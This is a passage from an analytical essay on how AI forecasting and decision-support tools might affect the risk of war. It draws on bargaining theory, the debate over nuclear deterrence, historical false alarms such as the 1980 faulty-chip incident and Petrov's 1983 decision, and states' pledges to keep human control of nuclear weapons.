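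A forecaster that always identified B's type would remove that risk, but a good, imperfect one available only to A could raise it. Suppose B is tough with probability 65%. The greedy demand is then worth 0.675 to A, so A asks for 0.7 instead and there is no war. Suppose A then acquires a forecaster that sorts such disputes into two equal groups, one in which B is tough 90% of the time and another in which B is tough 40% of the time. In the second group the greedy demand is worth 0.8, so A makes it, and B fights in 40% of those cases. The overall risk of war rises from zero to 20%, even though the forecasts are well calibrated and A makes better decisions by its own standards.

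A state could ask its rival whether it would fight, but a reluctant rival has good reason to say yes. On 18 July 1914 the German foreign secretary wrote that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Three days later the Russian foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. To be believed, a state has to do something a bluffing state would avoid, such as mobilising troops, and that brings war closer. An AI adviser that could tell a bluff from a real warning would reduce the need for such steps, until the rival worked out which signs it relied on and began to fake them.

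The nearest thing to evidence comes from reconnaissance satellites, an older technology that exposed secrets. Early and Gartzke (2021) studied their effect on conflict between states in *Spying from Space*. Their summary for Good Authority, a political science website, reports that between 1950 and 2010 governments with such satellites were significantly less likely to suffer a large-scale attack, even after allowing for alliances, power and proximity. That is encouraging, but satellites mainly make surprise attacks harder, and few forecasters would do that.

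*AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* cites the satellite result as weak evidence that better prediction brings peace, but doubts that the result will carry over to AI prediction. States want to avoid war, but they also want good deals, which gives them a reason to make themselves hard for rivals to predict. Once satellites made activity on the ground visible, governments could turn to other forms of secrecy and espionage, such as hacking. The essay also cites a model by Adam Meirowitz and Anne Sartori in which states that begin with no military secrets choose to create some, for instance by arming unpredictably. It concludes that better prediction by a great power would make war with a small power less likely but would have little effect on the risk of war between two great powers.

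### Misperception

Fearon's model assumes that states reason perfectly from what they know. Real leaders do not, and Jervis (1988), in *War and Misperception*, thinks that on balance they see too much hostility in others. Leaders with peaceful intentions tend to assume that everybody else can see they are peaceful. When American troops advanced toward the Chinese border in Korea in 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson saw no danger that China would intervene to defend itself, because he thought the Chinese understood that the United States was no threat to them. China did intervene, and American leaders took this as proof of its unremitting hostility. Threats also get more attention than restraint. A new missile makes news, while the Soviet withdrawal of troops from Finland after the Second World War made little impression.

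Software might be good at correcting misperceptions between rival states. It could give a quiet withdrawal the same weight as a conspicuous deployment, or describe how a planned exercise would look to the rival. One side could use it alone, without sharing secrets or winning the rival's trust. However, a language model trained on the writings of one side's strategists might reproduce their suspicions, and experiments are needed to find out how it would behave in a crisis.

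The correct advice also depends on which mistake a government is making. If an aggressor doubts the other side's resolve, firmness may prevent a war. If two frightened states are misreading each other, firmness makes them more afraid. So the adviser has to judge intentions. Jervis notes that a state's intentions may be impossible to establish even afterwards, with all the records open, and historians still cannot be sure whether Britain judged Germany correctly before 1914. A developer can check a model's forecast of an invasion against what happened, but it is much harder to check the model's judgment of whether a government that never invaded had meant to.

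Intercepted messages could reassure a government about its rival's intentions. Jervis repeats a historian's view that the Tsar's telegrams to his ambassador in London would have reassured even the most suspicious minister in Disraeli's cabinet. But a government that knew its rival could read its telegrams could write them to deceive, so they would stop being convincing. An AI system that read intercepted messages would have the same problem.

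Correcting a misperception would not always prevent war. Jervis argues that Britain and France would have fought sooner and on better terms if they had understood Hitler, and that Hitler might have found more effective tactics if he had understood them. War would still have come, because both sides preferred it to the concessions that peace required. Jervis also doubts that the misread intentions of July 1914 were crucial, since Germany would probably have fought even if it had known that it would face Britain, France and Russia together. A good forecast of the war itself might have stopped it, because all the participants expected it to be short. Jervis thinks the Kaiser, the Tsar and the Austrian emperor would have preferred to make concessions if they had known that it would last four years.

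Leaders already know that nuclear war would be a catastrophe, and Jervis finds it hard to see how the old errors of judgement could start one, since either side can back down at the last moment. In the bargaining model, costs that large make both sides prefer any possible split to war, however much they disagree about who would win. Nuclear war could still start in other ways, including through a false alarm. A leader may have made a public commitment in the mistaken belief that the other side would retreat, or a government may have given local commanders authority to fire. A leader may also decide that war is coming regardless and that striking first is the only way to limit the damage. Good advice could help in this last case by showing that war was not inevitable, but it could not change how much there was to gain from striking first.

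### Promises that nobody can enforce

The advantage of striking first belongs to the second family of causes, in which both sides see the situation accurately and still cannot make a deal. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers. Each prefers peace to a face-to-face gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can trust the other to keep a truce because there is no sheriff to enforce it.

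Suppose A's chance of winning in the model is 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.5 if B does, with costs of 0.1 as before. A now wants more than 0.6 (0.7 − 0.1) to refrain from attacking, and B will concede less than 0.6 (0.5 + 0.1). No bargaining range remains, though neither side holds a false belief that a forecaster could correct. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages are often large enough to eliminate the range on their own. More often they narrow it, which makes bluffing and other problems more dangerous.

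He thinks preventive war is the more common case, and here accurate advice can do harm. Suppose the prize is worth 1 a year and B values each year at 0.9 times the year before, so holding the whole prize forever is worth 10 to B. Fighting a war would reduce B's total payoff by 1, once. A has a 0.3 chance of winning a war this year and a 0.6 chance in any later year.

- If B fights now, it wins everything with probability 0.7. That is worth 7, less the cost of 1, which makes 6.
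- If B waits, A will use its new strength to demand 0.7 of the prize every year. B keeps 0.3 a year from next year on, which is worth 2.7 today. Even if A concedes the entire prize this year, B's total is only 3.7.

So B attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it fears that A will invade. Fearon's general condition for such an attack is δp₂ − p₁ > cB(1 − δ)², where δ is the yearly discount factor (0.9 here) and p₁ and p₂ are A's chances of winning before and after its rise.

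Suppose B had not noticed A's growth and expected the odds to stay at 0.3. B would then expect about 0.6 of the prize each year, worth 6 in all, and would gain nothing by attacking. An adviser that corrected this error would lead B to attack. But correcting an error could also prevent a war. Germany went to war in 1914 partly because its leaders thought that time was against them, a belief that Jervis links in part to a mistaken faith in the power of the offensive. A convincing forecast that a rival will not pull ahead removes the motive for preventive war.

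*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies this reasoning to the race to build powerful AI, and claims that commitment problems create a significant risk of a pre-emptive attack before one state succeeds. Forethought hopes forecasts will help people anticipate new AI capabilities, but the losing side could use the same forecasts to estimate how long it had left to act.

For commitment problems, verification is more promising than prediction. Fearon points out that a rising state may want to limit its own growth to avoid an attack, but has difficulty proving that it has done so. The AI inspectors that proponents hope for would let it prove that it had limited its warheads or computing centres, and the declining state could then wait rather than attack.

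How much inspection helps depends on whether it leaves the other side time to respond. Inspectors can catch a breach but cannot punish it, and *Freeing Thucydides* makes the familiar point that once one party has disarmed, the others can break their promises at will. If a cheat needs two years to build new missiles and inspectors notice within a month, the other side can rearm. Detection comes too late if the breach takes only an hour, as with a surprise attack by existing forces. Some promises also leave nothing to inspect. In the example, B mainly worries that A will press its advantage in future negotiations, and no inspector can verify this year what a government will demand in ten years.

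### Finding the hidden missiles

In that example, B attacks if its losses from war would be less than 6, or about the value of holding the whole prize for six years. Retaliation by a nuclear state would cause far greater losses, so nuclear weapons should deter preventive wars as well as most others. But deterrence works only if enough of the weapons survive a first strike.

The same analysis that clarifies a crisis could put a rival's nuclear forces at risk. An officer who wants to reassure a president that no attack is coming would like to know that the rival's mobile launchers are in their garrisons and its submarines are on ordinary patrols. A system that can establish this has located the launchers and submarines, and the rival cannot tell whether the system's owner intends to use that information for reassurance or for an attack.

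Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, think AI probably will not end mutual deterrence. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, they considered three ways a state could escape retaliation: destroying all of a rival's weapons at once, cutting the communications that carry the launch order, or shooting down whatever the rival fired back.

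Submarines are the hardest targets. They hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean, seawater blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they sometimes collide without hearing each other. AI could combine faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors and satellites, but the defender could play recordings of submarine noise and use other decoys. Mobile launchers look more vulnerable, since the United States probably already has more images and intercepts than its analysts can review, and AI could shrink the area an attacker had to search. But launchers could also be protected cheaply, with netting over roads, dummy vehicles and faster driving.

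The attacker has to find nearly all of the enemy's nuclear weapons at the same moment, because one surviving submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, and it cannot rehearse the attack. Lalwani asks whether a president who was told that an AI system had located all of China's nuclear weapons would believe it. Cutting communications might not prevent retaliation either, since British submarines carry sealed instructions from the prime minister for use if the country is destroyed. The attacker could also try to shoot down surviving missiles. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a defense system that might cost about $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's.

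Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, takes the opposite view. He argues that each step toward a disarming strike has been physically possible for years but too expensive. By the mid-2030s, AI could cut the cost of designing and making military hardware by a factor of ten for whichever country leads. That country could afford radar satellites that spot submarine wakes, swarms of underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit. Accurate low-yield warheads might also reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands, which would weaken the taboo against it. The lagging country could build more missiles, but without the same cost savings.

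Pimpale is right that deterrence depends on relative costs, but his figures do not quite support his conclusion. In his example, an interceptor falls from $10 million to $100,000 while the missile it stops still costs $1 million. That is a hundredfold fall, and the tenfold fall he forecasts would only make the two cost the same. He also cites the accounts of two launch companies, where research and administration make up between about half and 70% of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale expects parts and materials to get cheaper too, because much of what suppliers charge for is design and testing, but his forecast then depends on savings throughout the supply chain. Dummy launchers are already cheap without any of these savings.

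Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the stronger argument if AI improves at a pace that rivals can match. They concede that very rapid progress could create dangerous periods, particularly if the advance is in software for analyzing existing intelligence. A rival can see a country filling the ocean with sensors, but it may never learn that the country has new software that can interpret its old satellite images.

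Even a secure deterrent can become more dangerous to keep. Winter-Levy expects states that feel exposed to build more warheads, drive their launchers faster and perhaps let lower-ranking officers order a launch, all of which make accidents more likely. Pimpale expects such reactions well before anyone finishes the satellites and interceptors. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, reviews arguments on both sides in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He adds that the less confident a state is in its second strike, the more likely it is to automate its own nuclear systems in dangerous ways. He also acknowledges that no empirical evidence yet settles the disagreement between the optimists and the pessimists.

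A government that wants better advice without frightening its rival might therefore keep forecasting separate from tracking the rival's weapons. A forecasting system that uses speeches, trade figures and diplomatic reports does not threaten the rival's submarines, although it may help its owner bargain harder. But a system that merges live sensor data to follow individual launchers is a targeting system, even if its owner calls it something else.

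### How far theory reaches

The bargaining model bears most directly on the fourth of the five conditions, lower risk after rivals respond. In the cases of the greedy demand and the rising rival, a tool could meet the first three conditions and still fail the fourth. The model also helps with the fifth by identifying a harm, the exposure of hidden forces, that a test of forecasting accuracy would never detect.

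The theory offers little on the other questions. Whether software can forecast a crisis is an empirical matter. In Fearon's model, states already use everything they know, so the question of whether leaders would use the software does not arise. Decision-makers in the model also never make mistakes, so it cannot show how often a machine would correct them, though Jervis's cases suggest where mistakes are likely.

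We also cannot work out from theory what share of the risk comes from misjudgement. *War Is in the Error Term*, a reply to Fearon, argues that his conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads. If that is right, even a historian with complete records of every past crisis could not say exactly which wars a better adviser would have prevented.

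## Warning and advice systems in nuclear command

Fearon's model leaves out errors in reading warning systems, but the people and computers that watch for missiles have made many mistakes. Declassified American files, East German secret police papers and the recollections of Soviet officers describe in detail what the machines reported in some of these cases and how people responded. None of the machines used AI in the modern sense, but they advised people who made the final decision and sometimes had only minutes to do so. Their history is therefore the closest thing to a track record for AI advice in nuclear command.

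### How the American system handled an alarm

In 1979, any warning of an attack on North America went through NORAD, a joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. Infrared satellites looked for the exhaust of rising missiles, and ground radars detected the missiles some minutes later. The two sensor types rely on different physics, so something that caused a false reading in one was unlikely to cause one in the other. NORAD's computers analysed the data and sent the results to Strategic Air Command (SAC) in Nebraska, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and a backup centre in Maryland. These three command posts also received some sensor data directly, mainly from the satellites and from radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles.

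Officers evaluated alarms in conference calls. Duty officers held a missile display conference whenever a signal needed explaining. If NORAD's commander thought an attack was possible, senior officers joined a threat assessment conference, which triggered the first protective measures, such as getting airborne command posts off the ground. The last step was a missile attack conference, which included the president.

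In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted 1,544 routine display conferences in 1979 and another 78 about detections that might have threatened North America. They found four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980, and no missile attack conference had ever been held.

Two of the four alarms began with real objects in flight, and the other two began inside NORAD's computers. In October 1979 a falling rocket body appeared on radar as a missile launched by a submarine, and in March 1980 one of four missiles in a Soviet training launch seemed to be heading for the United States. The October alarm reached William Odom, military assistant to President Carter's national security adviser, by telephone at about four in the morning. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* quotes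 him as wondering "how to use the remaining four or five minutes".

### Test data on live screens, 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. NORAD alerted its interceptors, and ten fighters took off. The aircraft from which a president would command a nuclear war also took off, without the president. Robert Gates, who later ran the CIA, wrote that the national security adviser's military aide, William Odom, phoned the adviser that night to report 2,200 incoming missiles, but researchers have since questioned the story.

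The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that engineers were testing NORAD's new computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. Newspapers had mistakenly reported that somebody loaded a training tape by accident. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

The alarm also did diplomatic damage. The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Marshall Shulman, a State Department adviser, thought the American reply was insulting. He also wrote that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him. Journalists asked whether Soviet officers might see American forces going on alert and raise their own alert in response. An unnamed defence official could only hope that the Soviet safeguards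 were as good as the American ones.

GAO, Congress's auditor, thought the failure was preventable. According to its report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), NORAD responded by spending $16 million on a separate test site to keep software testing off the live system. A smarter adviser reading the same screen might well have been fooled, since the simulation was meant to look like an attack. Software that compared the screen with the raw sensor data could have caught the error.

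### A faulty chip, 1980

At 2:25 in the morning on 3 June 1980, a screen at SAC showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. NORAD had detected nothing, but about two minutes after the first signal SAC's duty controller ordered bomber and tanker crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared and the crews shut the engines down. Then the screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. At 2:37 a Pentagon display showed 200 submarine-launched missiles, and a little later a display showed 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed.

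Hart and Goldwater found that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors showed no launches, the numbers followed no pattern that a real attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. Even so, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the alarm to a threat assessment conference at 2:49, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off. The alert lasted 33 minutes. The senators explain the conference as a way to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. Pavel Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs the timeline from the documents and finds that explanation far too generous, because he sees no reason why the officers could not have ended the incident much earlier.

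Three days later NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, and the error recurred. SAC's screen showed 2,000 missiles and the crews went to their aircraft again, although by then everybody knew that the system could produce false messages. NORAD formally ruled out an attack within four minutes, and SAC ended its alert 13 minutes later.

The cause was a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD checked its lines to the other posts by constantly sending them a message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the missile counts would go. The chip changed some of the zeros to 2s at random. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its officers could not see the numbers that were alarming the other posts.

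Better software would have helped here, even without AI. GAO attributed the problem to insufficient checking of outgoing messages. NORAD added a standard error check, in which the computer calculates a number from each message's contents and attaches it, so that a corrupted message no longer matches its number. It also changed the format of the test messages and installed a display of the messages it was sending. SAC told its duty officer to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor feeds, under most conditions, before alerting the crews.

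The investigators disagreed about how dangerous the incident was. Hart and Goldwater concluded that people had done their jobs when the machines failed, and that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war. GAO testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". Both descriptions fit the facts. Nobody considered launching a missile, and engines that have been started can easily be shut off, but SAC acted twice on a display that its own sensor data contradicted.

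Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees very little. The officers had checklists for responding to an attack, but none for a machine that was behaving strangely. He asks the reader to imagine that they had received a situation assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of the numbers. A phone call to NORAD might not settle the matter if nobody there knew how the system had reached its assessment. The errors of 1980 were also unusually easy to spot, because random 2s look like nonsense. A modern AI system that goes wrong is more likely to give a coherent account of an attack, without the inconsistencies that made the officers suspicious.

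### Petrov's five missiles, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding the bunker south of Moscow that received signals from the Soviet Union's warning satellites. Relations with the West were very bad. Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month, killing 269 people, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes how the United States was openly planning to put new missiles in Europe. The computer reported one missile launched from the United States, then four more. It gave the warning its highest reliability rating, and readings from other satellites in the system agreed.

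Petrov reported a false alarm, and he was right. Sunlight reaching the satellite's infrared sensors had triggered the warning. The research institute Chatham House, which relies mainly on Petrov's own interviews, gives several reasons for his decision. No radar or telescope had confirmed the launches. He thought nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles from a single base, and he didn't believe the United States would attack without warning. He also thought the system's reported confidence level was technically impossible under those conditions. He was an engineer who had spent several weeks debugging the main computer, and he was on duty only because a colleague was ill. Even so, he later put the odds that the alarm was false at 50/50.

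The BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* probably overstates the importance of Petrov's decision when it describes it as a breach of instructions that may have saved the world. The computer may have passed the warning to the general staff automatically, and Chatham House reports a widespread belief that Soviet policy was to launch only once an attack was under way. Podvig doubts that Petrov prevented a strike single-handedly.

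Software could have helped in two ways. Engineers can calculate the sun's position, so a program could have flagged the minutes when glare was likely. But they would have had to think of glare first, and a learning system trained on the short record of a new satellite network might never have seen that alignment. An accurate reliability rating would have been more useful, because the computer reported complete confidence without radar data, which was half of the usual evidence.

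Petrov's response is also only a single case. Researchers have since put volunteers in a situation modelled on his to see how they would respond to such a warning.

### The Norwegian rocket, 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a rocket from the island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It was larger than Norway's earlier research rockets, and Russian radar operators at Olenegorsk, in the Arctic, thought it looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine and passed on a warning. According to Chatham House, Russian officials considered the possibility that a single missile was meant to blind their radars before a larger attack.

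The sensors had worked perfectly, but the Russian military had not received Norway's notice of the rocket launch. Five weeks before the launch, the Norwegian foreign ministry had written to Russia and Norway's other neighbours, giving the site, the dates and the areas where the parts would fall. By one account the Russian foreign ministry never passed the notice to the military, and by another it got lost in the mail.

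Many writers say that President Boris Yeltsin received, within minutes, the briefcase used to authorise a launch. Chatham House finds it unclear when he became involved, and some experts think officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) cites a former CIA official who called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. It also reports that Moscow quickly realised the mistake and stood down.

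AI decision support would have been most useful in this case. Software that read incoming notices, extracted dates and flight paths, and compared them with each new radar track could have shown the operators within seconds that Norway had announced a launch from that spot. But someone would still have had to enter the letter into the system. Russia and the United States had centres for exchanging such notices, but Norway and Russia had none, and Chatham House observed that they still had not set one up.

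### RYAN, the programme that looked for an attack

Those alarms lasted minutes, but the KGB spent most of a decade on RYAN, whose name comes from the Russian for nuclear missile attack. In May 1981 Brezhnev and Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, told a conference of its officers that the United States was preparing for nuclear war. The KGB then ordered its officers abroad to look for signs of a first strike. A CIA study (1997) concluded that the Soviet fear was probably genuine, though some Western observers had dismissed it as propaganda.

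*Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, presents East German files that include a catalogue of 292 indicators for officers to look for, among them activity in the White House parking lot. Under earlier instructions, officers had to find out how much blood was in blood banks and watch the heads of churches and banks. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, officers had to report alarming signs even when they did not believe them. The reports then alarmed Moscow, which asked for more.

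Some of the people in charge saw that the indicators could mislead them. In 1984 the KGB's deputy director for foreign intelligence talked about "the problem of not getting deceived" by them. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, wanted constant checks on whether events really amounted to a crisis. The monthly reports continued until April 1989.

Alongside the agents, the KGB ran a computer model. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a secret American review that is now largely declassified, describes it. The model held some 40,000 weighted items of military, political and economic data, based on the factors that Soviet analysts thought had been decisive in the Second World War. About 200 employees kept it up to date. It scored the Soviet Union's combined power relative to that of the United States, which was set at 100. The analysts thought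 60 was safe and 70 comfortable. By 1984 the score was 45. If it had dropped below 40, the KGB and the military would have told the political leadership that they could not guarantee the country's security.

The model may have been fairly accurate, since the Soviet economy was falling behind. But KGB analysts wrongly assumed that the United States might launch a surprise attack if it ever became decisively stronger, so they treated a falling score as a growing threat. The program did not test that assumption, so better software would have produced a more precise score but the same false conclusion. The agents' reports would have misled a modern language model as well, because the officers who wrote them had orders to find signs of an attack.

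The board found no sign that the Politburo had based war plans on the model, and called its influence on the leadership "not clear". But it suspected that Soviet leaders, nearly all trained as engineers, would have found a numerical model persuasive. It also worried about Soviet military doctrine, which favoured striking first if an enemy nuclear attack seemed imminent.

During Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983 that practised the release of nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union put aircraft in East Germany and Poland on heightened alert. In two reports the next year, American intelligence said it strongly believed that Soviet leaders saw no genuine danger of war. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, reviewing the episode later, thought the evidence could not support such confidence. It wanted analysts to give several possible explanations, with the probability of each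 and the harm that could follow from wrongly rejecting it. A forecasting system could do this routinely. A one in five chance that the Soviet fear was real, for example, would probably have justified changing the exercise.

### What an alarm is worth

How much an alarm should worry a leader depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Bayes' rule combines the two:

P(attack | alarm) = d × p ÷ [d × p + f × (1 − p)]

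Here p is the chance of an attack on a given night, estimated without considering the alarm. The detection rate d is the chance that the system raises an alarm if there is an attack, and the false alarm rate f is the chance that it raises one if there isn't.

Suppose that the chance of an attack on an ordinary night is 1 in a million, which is roughly what the superforecasters' estimate of a 1% chance of nuclear catastrophe by 2045 implies. The system detects 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm per 1,000 nights. Then:

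- d × p = 0.99 × 0.000001 = 0.00000099
- f × (1 − p) ≈ 0.001
- P(attack | alarm) ≈ 0.00000099 ÷ 0.00100099 ≈ 0.001, or 0.1%

Suppose a warning system is right on 99.9% of nights and the chance of an attack is 1 in 1 million a night. About 999 in 1,000 of its alarms will be false. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 1,000 a night, about half of its alarms will be real.

The real warning system gave false alarms more often than that in 1979 and 1980, when it led to four threat assessment conferences in about 21 months, or one every 160 nights. At that rate, an alarm during the crisis would have been real about 14% of the time, and an alarm on an ordinary night would have been real about once in 6,000 times.

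Better software would lower f, and a second, independent sensor would lower it much further. The table gives the chance that an alarm means an attack.

| System | Ordinary night (1 in a million) | Crisis (1 in 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| One false alarm per 1,000 nights | 0.1% | 50% |
| One false alarm per 10,000 nights | 1% | 91% |
| Two independent sensors, each with one false alarm per 1,000 nights, that both report an attack | 50% | 99.9% |

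Cutting false alarms tenfold makes each remaining one more convincing. Suppose a president would launch only if an attack seemed at least 80% likely. During a crisis, an alarm from the older system raises the president's estimate to 50%, which is too low to launch, but an alarm from the better system raises it to 91%, and the president launches. Over 30 nights of crisis, the better system lowers the chance of a false alarm from 3% to 0.3%, but it raises the chance that a false alarm causes a nuclear war from zero to 0.3%.

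That result depends on the threshold. A president who would wait for explosions regardless of any warning, trusting that American submarines would survive to retaliate, would gain from the better system and lose nothing. The danger is greatest for a state that thinks it must launch quickly or lose its weapons.

People also learn from false alarms. If a system gives one false alarm every 1,000 nights, a crew sees one about every three years. At one every 10,000 nights, a crew could go 27 years without seeing any. Chatham House thinks that Petrov and the general staff doubted the satellites partly because the system had failed so often. An officer who had never known the system to be wrong would have less reason to hesitate.

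The formula also shows how RYAN and the satellites could have made each other more dangerous. A programme that persuades leaders that an attack is coming raises p, and a glitch in another system then looks like confirmation. If RYAN had raised a Soviet commander's estimate from 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000, an alarm that warranted a 0.1% probability of attack would have seemed to warrant about 50%. An AI forecaster that overestimated a rival's hostility would likewise make false alarms more convincing in every warning system its owner used.

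### The case for AI

The strongest case for AI in warning systems is that many of these errors left evidence that a machine could have found. In 1980 command posts were receiving different missile counts, and in 1995 a letter had already described the rocket. Software can compare thousands of sources continuously, which a tired duty officer cannot. It can also show the basis for its confidence, such as the fact that no radar has detected the missiles yet.

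Developers have plenty of data for some of this work. Hart and Goldwater counted 3,703 routine display conferences in the 18 months to June 1980, and every one followed a real physical signal or a change in the sensors. Developers could use records like these, along with the many test launches that satellites have recorded, to train a system to tell a rocket from a fire or a reflection.

Forecasting could help earlier, in the days and weeks when leaders form their estimate of p. An adviser that correctly identified an exercise as routine would make later alarms less frightening. This benefit depends on judging intentions accurately, which the KGB's model failed to do.

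### Rare events and deception

A model can learn what a missile launch looks like, but there is no archive of nuclear attacks from which it could learn to distinguish a launch that begins a nuclear war from one that does not. Developers would have to use simulations, which include only the attacks that somebody has imagined.

Even the false alarm rate is hard to establish. By a standard rule of thumb, a system that has run for n nights without a false alarm has a nightly rate below 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take 30,000 nights without a false alarm, or about 82 years. Engineers could replay old sensor data much faster, but past faults came from things nobody had thought to record or test, such as glare at an unusual angle or a chip in the communications equipment.

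An adversary can also exploit what the system has learned. Petrov's rule that nobody starts a war with five missiles is sensible, but an enemy that knew a computer applied it might begin with a few missiles aimed at the capital or the radars. An attacker who knew that a filter dismissed signals resembling sunlight could try to imitate them. Hart and Goldwater raised a similar worry in 1980 when they asked whether the crews who dealt so well with false data could have recognised a real attack if false data had come first.

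Combining sources also has a drawback. In the table, two sensors are far more convincing than one because they fail independently. If one AI system reads both and reports a single probability, a fault in that system affects both at once. In 1980, officers could find the error because the raw feeds still reached them by another route. The agreement between satellites in 1983 was much weaker evidence because they belonged to the same network.

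Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who judge whether an attack is under way separate from those who respond to it. An AI adviser that both assessed the attack and recommended a response would recombine the two jobs.

### Minutes gained and minutes spent

Earlier improvements in warning did not always give leaders more time to think, a benefit that supporters of AI in nuclear command often expect from faster analysis. The advisory board estimated that Soviet radars could give about 13 minutes' warning of American land-based missiles in the 1970s. New radars and satellites had raised this to about 30 minutes by 1983. Then NATO put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, and by Soviet calculations the warning time for Moscow fell to about eight minutes, less than before the improvements. The calculation was wrong, since the Pershings could not reach Moscow from their planned sites,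 but the Soviet Union appears to have believed it.

Over the same years, the Soviet Union learned to fire faster. Before 1980, its submarines on duty had to be able to launch within four hours of an order. Sometime between 1982 and 1985, they became able to launch within 20 minutes. Warning time improved too, but in most circumstances Soviet leaders would still have had at most ten minutes to decide.

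The same could happen with AI. If it cut the analysis of a warning from three minutes to one, a president with ten minutes could gain two. Planners might leave those minutes to the president, or use them to get more bombers off the ground or add options to the briefing. A rival that expected a faster response might move its missiles closer or shorten its procedures.

Governments can choose to spend the time saved by faster software on checking warnings. After June 1980, SAC's duty officer had to compare two sets of data before sending crews to their aircraft, which made the response slightly slower and a mistake less likely. A similar rule that set a minimum time for checking would do more to preserve a president's time to decide than faster software would.

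### What armed forces want and what governments have promised

General Cotton said in 2024 that US Strategic Command, which took over SAC's nuclear mission, wants AI to handle sensor data but not launch decisions. This would put AI roughly where NORAD's computers were in 1980, between the sensors and the people who read the screens.

Armed forces already have AI decision support in conventional war, where they have tended to use the time it saves to move faster, as in the 20-second approvals reported with Lavender. In American exercises with Maven, software that helps staff find and choose targets, about 20 people did work that had occupied some 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq, according to a 2024 study by Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University. If the number of targets stays the same, each one gets about a hundredth of the human attention. Nuclear warning crews rarely face real alarms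 and have no queue of targets to clear, but officers trained on systems that reward fast approval might bring that habit with them.

Seven of the nine nuclear states have said in some form that people will keep control of nuclear weapons, but their commitments differ in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France promised to maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, which covers advice as well as launch. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed human control only over the decision to use the weapons. That wording would leave either country free to automate everything the decision-maker sees.

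In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command. It urged nuclear states to declare that command systems using AI would stay under human control and would never start a nuclear launch on their own. The United States and Russia voted against it. General Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and there is no agreed way to inspect the software.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed that some joint guardrails were needed but gave no details, while China said in its account that AI should always remain under human control. Voice of America reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks included that claim.

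None of the incidents from 1979 to 1995 would have broken these pledges of human control, because people were in control throughout. Even Perimeter, which the Soviet Union developed in the 1980s in case an attack killed its leaders, kept a few officers in a bunker. If the system lost contact with the leadership and detected nuclear explosions, those officers could launch rockets that would transmit firing orders to the missiles. These pledges rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but they do not require that the people in control have accurate information or time to question it.

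Another agreement may address that problem more directly. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a channel with China for reporting AI incidents. If it works, an officer in either country whose software reports a launch by the other would have someone to ask about the warning.

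## Tests of how well AI forecasts events

The American warning system raised four serious alarms in 1979 and 1980, far too few to measure how often an AI adviser in its place would be right. Researchers know much more about ordinary forecasting because they can check thousands of predictions against what happened. In 2026, AI systems matched the best human forecasters on some forecasting tests. That is good evidence of accuracy, but the first of the five conditions requires accuracy on the questions that decide a crisis, and most test questions are about other things.

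### The Brier score

Forecasting tests usually report a Brier score, the average squared gap between the probabilities someone gave and what happened, where an event counts as 1 if it happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a ceasefire by June at 70% and the chance of a coup by July at 20%. The ceasefire happens and the coup does not:

- Ceasefire: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09
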